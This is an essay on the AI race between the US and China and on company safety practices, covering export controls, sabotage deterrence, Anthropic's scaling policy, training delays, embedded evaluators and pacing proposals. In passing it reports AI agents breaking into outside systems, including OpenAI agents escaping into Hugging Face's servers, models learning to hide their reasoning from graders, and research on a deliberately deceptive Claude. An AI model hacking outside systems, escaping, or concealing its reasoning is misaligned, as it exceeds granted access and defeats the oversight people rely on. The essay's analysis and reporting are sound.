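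But China's aims could change, and American progress may be changing them. Mint reports that when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling, because a country that sees its rival racing may conclude that it has to race too. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is that predictable.

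American companies have also had a financial interest in talking about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the theme to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, placed a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War". This financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence than the companies' word, but it doesn't prove that the threat is imaginary, because a company can profit from a true claim.

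### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Even a country that could win might regret racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- misaligned AGI takes power from people;
- a person or group uses well-aligned AGI to dominate everyone else;
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
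- a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until it collapses;
- people gradually hand over control to AI systems that each do what their users want.

Solving alignment removes only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AGI. Some other dangers could arise long after the first AGI is built, so the winner of the race would still face them.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find its enemy's submarines and missiles, that country might hope to destroy them all at once. The enemy would then have reason to launch at the first ambiguous sign of an attack. Swarms of autonomous weapons could disable the systems that command nuclear forces, or do so much conventional damage that the victim threatened to use nuclear weapons. And if militaries let AI speed up their decisions, leaders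 would have less time to notice a false alarm or call the other side.

A race makes these dangers harder to handle because many of the remedies are political. Legislatures need time to write good laws, and rival governments need time to agree on what the loser of the race can expect from the winner. Racing countries also keep their work secret, which makes public scrutiny difficult.

Racing also hinders technical safety research. Much of this research consists of tests meant to show when a model has become too dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrives. Supporters of a race reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants. That is true, but a slower developer would eventually reach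 the same models and have longer to learn from each.

Their stronger reply is that all these dangers would be worse if an authoritarian state won. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The fear is that the Chinese Communist Party would use AGI to abolish free elections wherever they exist and make its own rule permanent.

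The reply is convincing for deliberate misuse, although a small group could also seize control of AGI in a democracy. It is weaker for war, because either China or the United States could attack out of fear that the other would dominate it. For misaligned AI, the winner's system of government matters only if it affects how carefully the winner builds AGI, which it may. Qian told Mint that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society as American ones. But a race would tempt the more careful country to give up the precautions that were supposed to make its victory safer.

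How much extra risk is worth taking depends on how bad it would be to lose. For someone who considers domination by China a tenth as bad as human extinction, racing makes sense only if it lowers the chance of Chinese domination by more than ten percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of extinction. The case for racing is therefore strongest for people who think alignment is easy and China would probably win otherwise.

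### Chip export controls

Fear of a dominant rival is a reason to stop China from gaining a decisive advantage, but it does not follow that the United States must gain one. It could instead try to slow China, which it does mainly by restricting exports of the chips used to train and run AI models and of the machines that make those chips.

Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024 the United States has also banned exports to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

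China still gets many American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the legal limits, and one smuggling network moved, or tried to move, chips worth at least $160 million. The largest channel was renting chips in foreign data centres. In one case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there.

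Enforcement can help. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Chinese companies may soon lose access to rented chips as well, according to ChinaTalk. Three proposals to tighten the controls were before Congress at the start of December. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they would track Nvidia's chips abroad, tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three.

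American policy has been inconsistent, though. In January 2026 the government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. David Sacks, who said that every month of the American lead counts, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House.

It is hard to say how long the controls have delayed China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimated that they make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a price increase of that size gives only about two months. The real effect may be larger, because some chips are not for sale to Chinese companies at any price. But China is also held back by a shortage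 of money, and its companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. The controls have also not stopped China from catching up in some areas. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put China's best open models four to seven months behind the American frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Controls also have political drawbacks. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States needs for guided missiles and drones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this as the main obstacle to tougher measures. The controls have also made Xi more determined to make China self-sufficient in chips, and they make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KNBA that the obvious question for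 Beijing is what cooperation would look like with a country that is restricting its access to computing power.

Even so, controls seem a better response to the fear of China than building faster. They add to the American lead without requiring American companies to skip safety work. But the longer lead does not improve safety if those companies keep developing as fast as they can.

### Deterrence by sabotage

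A few weeks after his newspaper advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. The paper argues instead that states should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck any attempt. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival getting close would first use covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles against data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

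Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in the idea, mainly because it could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, but they doubt that it could last. Sabotage works best against huge data centres. As chips and algorithms improve, developers will eventually be able to train the same model with less equipment spread over more places, which may leave no obvious target.

Deterrence could also become more dangerous as companies improve their security. Even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe damage through cyberattacks, and AI may help defenders fix their weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence in a data centre might then bomb the site and start a nuclear war. Countries might also train AI systems to outwit and overpower a foreign enemy,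 which could encourage the power-seeking that safety researchers want to prevent.

The threat also works only if China and the United States each believe that the other would attack an advanced AI project. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off may not realise that its rival sees an ordinary training run as a threat to its survival. The danger of escalation therefore depends partly on whether officials in Beijing come to share the fears that *Qiushi* published in November.

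Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should adopt such a policy, since a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. The danger may arise even if states don't adopt one. A government convinced that its rival is months away from a decisive advantage will consider sabotage even if no one has announced a doctrine, and without an announced doctrine, the rival may get no warning of which projects the government would attack.

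## The case for careful companies staying in front, and how companies have behaved

Companies face a similar choice to governments. A company that thinks AGI is dangerous can refuse to build it, but if its rivals carry on, its refusal may only leave the work to people who worry less. Anthropic's founders reasoned this way and joined the race despite fearing it.

The argument for careful companies staying in front assumes that someone will build AGI whatever any single company does. If so, one company can't prevent AGI, but it may be able to influence how carefully the leading developers work. A company at the frontier can do safety research on the most capable models and show rivals that strong safeguards are compatible with commercial success. Lawmakers may also listen more to a company that builds the technology than to one that stopped.

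Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example of such research from 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was building a version of Claude with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, thought it might, because crude deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the deception disappeared, he might not have tried hard enough to create it. Tests on a weak model can't answer the question, because the model may be unable to deceive anyone well.

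Such research requires access to strong models, but a researcher can have access without working for the leading company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It could do so only because Anthropic invited it, so this alternative depends on companies being willing to let outsiders in.

The argument for joining the race requires a careful company to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds by speeding up the race. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AGI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if a careless company builds it and a 10 per cent risk if a careful one does. A careful company that joins and has an even chance of finishing first lowers the overall risk from 20 to 15 per cent. If its example also leads rivals to cut their own risk to 16 per cent, the overall risk falls to 13 per cent. But another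 strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and if the extra speed adds more than seven percentage points to the risk, the world would have been safer without the careful company. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people who have to guess them usually want to join.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends heavily on the "race to the top". Amodei uses the term to mean that one company can show that a responsible practice works, and competition will then push others to adopt it. Rivals can copy published safety techniques, and they may have to match a company's good practices to attract the best staff. Amodei rejects the reading that the name suggests, a sprint to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

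Amodei's main example comes from hiring. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He does not name the companies or the practices, so his account is hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that some candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

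Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up everyone else, and that the race to the top also works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks these admissions weaken the case. He sees Anthropic as running one race to superintelligence and another to better safety, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety standards are, in his view, woefully inadequate, and especially because the company could set an example from second or joint first place.

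Anthropic has sometimes taken a harder line on staying ahead than Amodei, its chief executive. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, listed the remark among his complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better.

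Another objection is that anyone can use this argument, and each person who acts on it adds a competitor to the race. OpenAI's founders used a version of it in 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they felt it had gone astray, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. OpenAI stayed in the race, so two of the three companies now in front exist partly because their founders wanted to make AI safer.

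Defenders of the strategy can reply that Google would have built these systems anyway, with no careful rival to keep up with. But ChatGPT, which came from a company founded to be careful, led Microsoft's chief executive to announce a race. The founders of a careful company cannot be sure it will stay careful, and they cannot withdraw it from the race if it doesn't.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is less certain that joining is wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. He is confident, though, that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances. This seems right, since a company that races because nobody can stop the race ought to try to make stopping it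 possible. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down partly does this, although he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The accusation that Anthropic is not safe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

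Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the center's three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Good evidence supports the charge about investors. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

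The signatories share this complaint despite disagreeing about almost everything else. Some have interests of their own, though. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). But Amodei had answered several of the same charges a month earlier, in his reply to Calvin. He listed decisions that he said had lost Anthropic business in the past year. The company had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, and in the meantime gave them only to selected partners, who used them to secure their own systems. Amodei thinks this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block so many harmless questions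 that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress that attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outside systems to a misconfiguration rather than the models' goals. He called the company's $500 billion of computing deals ordinary business and defended ending its promise to pause as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were costly but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

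The two sides are partly answering different questions. The argument for staying in front depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and Amodei's list is evidence that it sometimes has been. The signatories are asking whether Anthropic is careful enough for the technology it is trying to build, and it could easily be the most careful company in the industry without being that careful.

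### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are a good test of the race to the top because companies first copied them from one another and later weakened them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that under such a framework, a company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons. The results determine the model's risk level, and the company promises not to release the model until it has the safeguards for that level.

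In Anthropic's system, a level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or no more detailed than what an internet search finds. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. Other leading companies soon published their own frameworks. Amodei cited OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples in a 2025 newspaper article, which CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarises.

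This is the best evidence that competition can raise standards, though Anthropic's example was not the only influence. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments got 16 AI companies to promise to publish such frameworks. Amodei himself warned in the 2025 article that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as models became more powerful, and that it might take a law to make them continue.

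The promises in the frameworks were also easy to change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training a level 3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had set only broad thresholds for level 4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to later versions on the company's website. Anthropic did put the level 3 protections in place, so the framework still had some effect.

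In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company promised to announce any change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the revision meant that a careless company's release could lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, report that the company dropped its requirement to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It adopted public goals instead, and grades itself on them. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would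 set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

That argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023. A promise to pause alone matters only when rivals keep going, so Anthropic withdrew its promise in the very situation it was meant for. This is also the clearest case of competition lowering a standard, because Anthropic itself cited competition as a reason, along with political hostility to regulation. It had hoped that its policy would lead others to adopt similar ones, and it now suggested that this race to the top had not gone as planned. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim in November that the company's record validates its strategy.

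The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a feedback loop that can arise when companies loosen their commitments. They develop AI faster, which gives them all more reason to loosen their commitments again.

Anthropic did not give way on everything. In the same week, the US defence secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company dropped its limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let its models control weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans, and in November it was still fighting the administration in court. It gave up a promise that would have put it at a disadvantage to competitors but kept limits that angered a powerful customer, so competition seems to have weakened some of its standards much more than others.

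### Pauses and delays

Companies have also held models back when it was inconvenient. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to create biological weapons. The company was about to release the model, its rivals were rushing to release their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it only slightly late, though Amodei had ordered the tests without knowing how long the problem would take to resolve.

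By late September 2026, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, a spokesperson told the Associated Press (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

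METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Six weeks of development might therefore produce as much progress as 12 weeks did then. But Anthropic's six-week delay affected only one stage of training for one model, so the company did not give up all of that progress.

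Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, as in a race to the top, but other events could have led it to delay its training even without that example. Both companies had faced the same public alarm. That summer, AI agents from leading companies had broken into outside systems. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. Amodei had also called for a slowdown that month, before Anthropic's delay.

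OpenAI was still not cautious about everything. In September, the same month that it slowed work on its next models, it released GPT-6 Astra despite concerns that the model might be harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses these concerns.

### Financial pressure

Investors give companies another reason to hurry. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest share offering on record. It has to earn enough to pay for its enormous computing deals. Delaying the next model postpones the income from it and gives competitors time to win customers.

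Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) compares Anthropic's rising value with the history of its safety policy. The table adds the listing and the training delay that followed.

| Date | Anthropic's value | Commitment or decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About $4 billion | Promises to pause if safety falls behind |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Promise still in place |
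| February 2026 | $380 billion | Removes the promise |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion at listing | Delays pretraining by at least six weeks |

Until February, the dates fit the idea that Anthropic became less cautious as it had more to lose, but the later delay does not fit it well. Tech Trenches explicitly declines to claim that the money caused the change. Anthropic completed its $30 billion funding round 12 days before it announced the new policy, so it did not need the announcement to raise that money, though investors may have known about the policy in advance.

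The two leading companies drew opposite conclusions about going public. Kommersant (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026 because of potential safety problems. Anthropic argued that a listing would make it more transparent and therefore safer. Public companies have to disclose more about their finances and risks, and Anthropic's critics found the "virtuous cycle" in such a disclosure. But disclosure rules exist to protect investors and do not require a company to prove that its models are safe.

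Caution can also be good for business. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be using their warnings to win public favour and shape the rules for their industry. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk also distracts from present dangers such as the use of AI in war. On the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the delay apparently did not alarm shareholders.

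A company that profits from caution may still be sincere, and the race to the top depends on caution being profitable. However, investors, customers and job candidates can reward only what they can see. They will notice a pause, but they have little way of knowing how well a company monitors its own AI agents.

### What outsiders can see

Much of what the public knows about these companies comes from their own reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* examines the company's August 2026 risk report, which describes two failures. In one, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. In the other, models' written reasoning affected their grades during training, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but they also show that a company with a reputation for care makes serious mistakes. When companies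 are less open, outsiders depend more on evaluators such as METR and on employees who are free to talk.

This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 attracted so much attention. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in which the company's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, the kind of shared standard that a race to the top should produce. Jasmine Wang had publicly warned about the speed of development.

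OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It told the Wall Street Journal that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not explain in detail what the researchers had done.

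The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni understood the company to be accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

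Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell which account is true. A company may have good reasons to punish leaks, and competition gives it more. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from working closely with evaluators. In a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, the three researchers raised this fear and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

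For a broader comparison, the Future of Life Institute gathers evidence on each company up to a cut-off date, and outside reviewers grade the company in areas such as risk assessment and current harms. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight adequate to the systems they were building.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. The reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, to China's DeepSeek and to France's Mistral, which came last.

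These companies compete in much the same market, yet some improved while others got worse. This suggests that competition does not determine how a company behaves, and it supports Amodei's view that risk depends on who builds AI. It gives less support to his view that good examples lead other companies to improve, since xAI and Meta had the same examples to follow. But a change in rank is only a rough guide to whether a company has improved, because it can rise if the ones above it get worse.

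The ranking also reflects judgements about what safety requires. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, publish their models openly. Mistral's customers can add safeguards suited to their own needs, and the company sees a danger in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The Future of Life Institute is also not a neutral judge of the industry, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic.

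Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. This may have been a race to the bottom, since a company that kept its ban would have left the contracts to the others. But the companies might have dropped their bans even without competitors, because military demand for AI was growing and some executives believe that democracies need strong AI for their defence.

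## The case for continuing more slowly

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that a careful company that holds back alone only falls behind. Supporters of pacing conclude that all the leading companies should slow down together. They support building AGI, but only as fast as safety work can keep up.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

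### What supporters want

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

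The two leading companies have suggested international ways to slow development. Scientific American reports that Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause it, loosely modelled on missile treaties. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

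Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give access to outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In 2023 Amodei saw no good use for extra time, but he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

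On 30 November he proposed five principles for a US law, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

- companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models;
- outside evaluators work inside each company;
- a much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve future models;
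- the authorities can block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass a threshold and its safeguards have not kept up.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and proof of sufficient safeguards at each new level of capability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Amodei mainly wants time to make AI safe, whereas Altman and Brockman would keep some limit even after researchers had solved alignment.

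The two plans also differ on who should set the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Amodei wants the law to do so, while OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role.

### Whether extra time makes AI safer

How much safer an extra year or two would make AGI depends on how fast research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Suppose, as in some of Bostrom's scenarios, that AGI starts with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, two more years lower it to about 16 per cent. If each year removes half, the risk falls to 5 per cent. Only something like the faster rate would justify Amodei's hope of greatly reducing the risk.

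Anthropic's training delay provides a little evidence for continuing more slowly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical employees have moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 others will follow. A delay can evidently free people to work on safety. But the number of issues is little indication of how serious they were, and fixing software is much better understood than giving an AI system the right goals.

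For extra time to help, developers must also be able to act on what they learn. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Shared limits would strengthen that ability. A company with a rival a few weeks behind may feel unable to stop even after an alarming result, but it could stop if the rival had to stop too.

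Pacing would still give safety researchers new frontier models to study, which a halt in 2023 would not have done. However, the models of 2026 may be poor guides to superintelligence, just as Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were poor guides to today's. If so, researchers would learn less from one long delay now than from a shorter delay at each later stage.

Another objection is that unused computing power could cause a sudden jump in capabilities later. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year while a rule freezes the size of its training runs for two years. When the rule ends, the company can train a model with four times as much computing power as before, and researchers never get to study the models in between. The danger comes mainly from lifting a strict limit all at once. A rule that lets capabilities rise in small steps makes a sudden jump less likely, though someone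 would have to keep enforcing the steps while companies had the chips to go faster.

Less careful rivals could also catch up. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and he estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His plan therefore requires either a slowdown in China or a longer lead. His third step is to seek an agreement with China, and to lengthen the lead he wants the United States to block chip shipments to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres and do more against distillation. If neither effort succeeds, his reasoning implies that the United States could safely slow down for a year at most.

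### Embedded evaluators and risk assessments

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company, with access similar to an employee's, and checks its safety practices. Evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The other measures depend on evaluators because, without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has slowed down as it promised.

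Anthropic has voluntarily let evaluators in, and Amodei wants governments to make its rivals admit them too. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects that evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work at Anthropic, and that well-paid ones would get their money from the company's backers. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

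The early evidence partly supports him. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, and a law could reduce this conflict of interest by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

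Risk assessments before training would also address the harm that a model can do before its release. Anthropic has long supported compulsory assessments for models that companies release. But *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal issues by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 95 per cent of the OpenAI agents that escaped during the Hugging Face incident were running an internal research model.

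Under Amodei's proposal, agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the compulsory tests, but they could not test a model before its training begins. An assessment at that stage has to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, and the company that wants to train the model employs the people best placed to make those forecasts.

### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the time between generations could shrink until people can no longer follow what is happening. Amodei would prevent this by keeping each new frontier model away from research on its successors for a fixed period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

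A fixed wait for each generation of models hardly matters while development is slow, but it becomes the main limit once development is very fast. Suppose the next generation takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, any number of generations would take less than a year in total. With a 90-day wait for each, ten generations would take about three and a half years. With a 14-day wait, they would take less than a year and a half.

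Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment and may extend. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency lengthen the wait. For now, only Anthropic enforces its rule. Tech Trenches complains that the company has not said whether anyone checks that it waits the full 14 days or records which jobs used the new model.

The rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what that includes. Safety work is hard to separate from other research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more capable. The previous model can also continue the research during the wait. If it is nearly as good as the new one, the wait will delay the research much less than in the example.

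A law would have to deal with these problems and define what counts as a new model, since a developer could otherwise present a big advance as a series of small updates. It would also have to cover every leading company, because a wait at Anthropic does not slow Google down. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

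### Capability thresholds

Under a threshold system, a developer may go beyond a certain level of capability only with matching safeguards. For example, Holland & Knight suggest that a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate might have to pass specified alignment checks before further development or release.

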